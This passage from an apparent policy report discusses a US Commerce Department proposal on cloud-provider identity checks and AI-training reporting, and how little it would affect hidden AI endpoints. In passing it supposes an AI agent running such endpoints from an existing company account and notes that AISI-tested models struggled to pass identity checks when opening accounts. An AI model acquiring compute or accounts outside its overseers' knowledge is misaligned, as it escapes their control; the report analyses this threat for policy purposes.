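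The proposal rested on two presidential orders. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the October 2023 order, which was the basis for the reporting of AI training, but left the January 2021 order on customer identity in place. The department had not issued a final rule by mid-2025. Providers can check for a later decision in the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules.

Even if the department adopted the proposal unchanged, it would do little about the endpoints discussed here, because the employee, the intruder and the AI agent all use an existing company account. The reporting duty concerned training, so hosting a finished model on one GPU wouldn't trigger it.

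Identity checks would matter more if an agent or a criminal tried to open a new account. The models that AISI tested had trouble with these checks, which suggests that stricter ones could block some attempts. Stricter checks would also slow legitimate foreign customers and require providers to store more personal data, which thieves could steal. Small providers would struggle most with the cost, and some customers could move to hosts that the rule doesn't cover.
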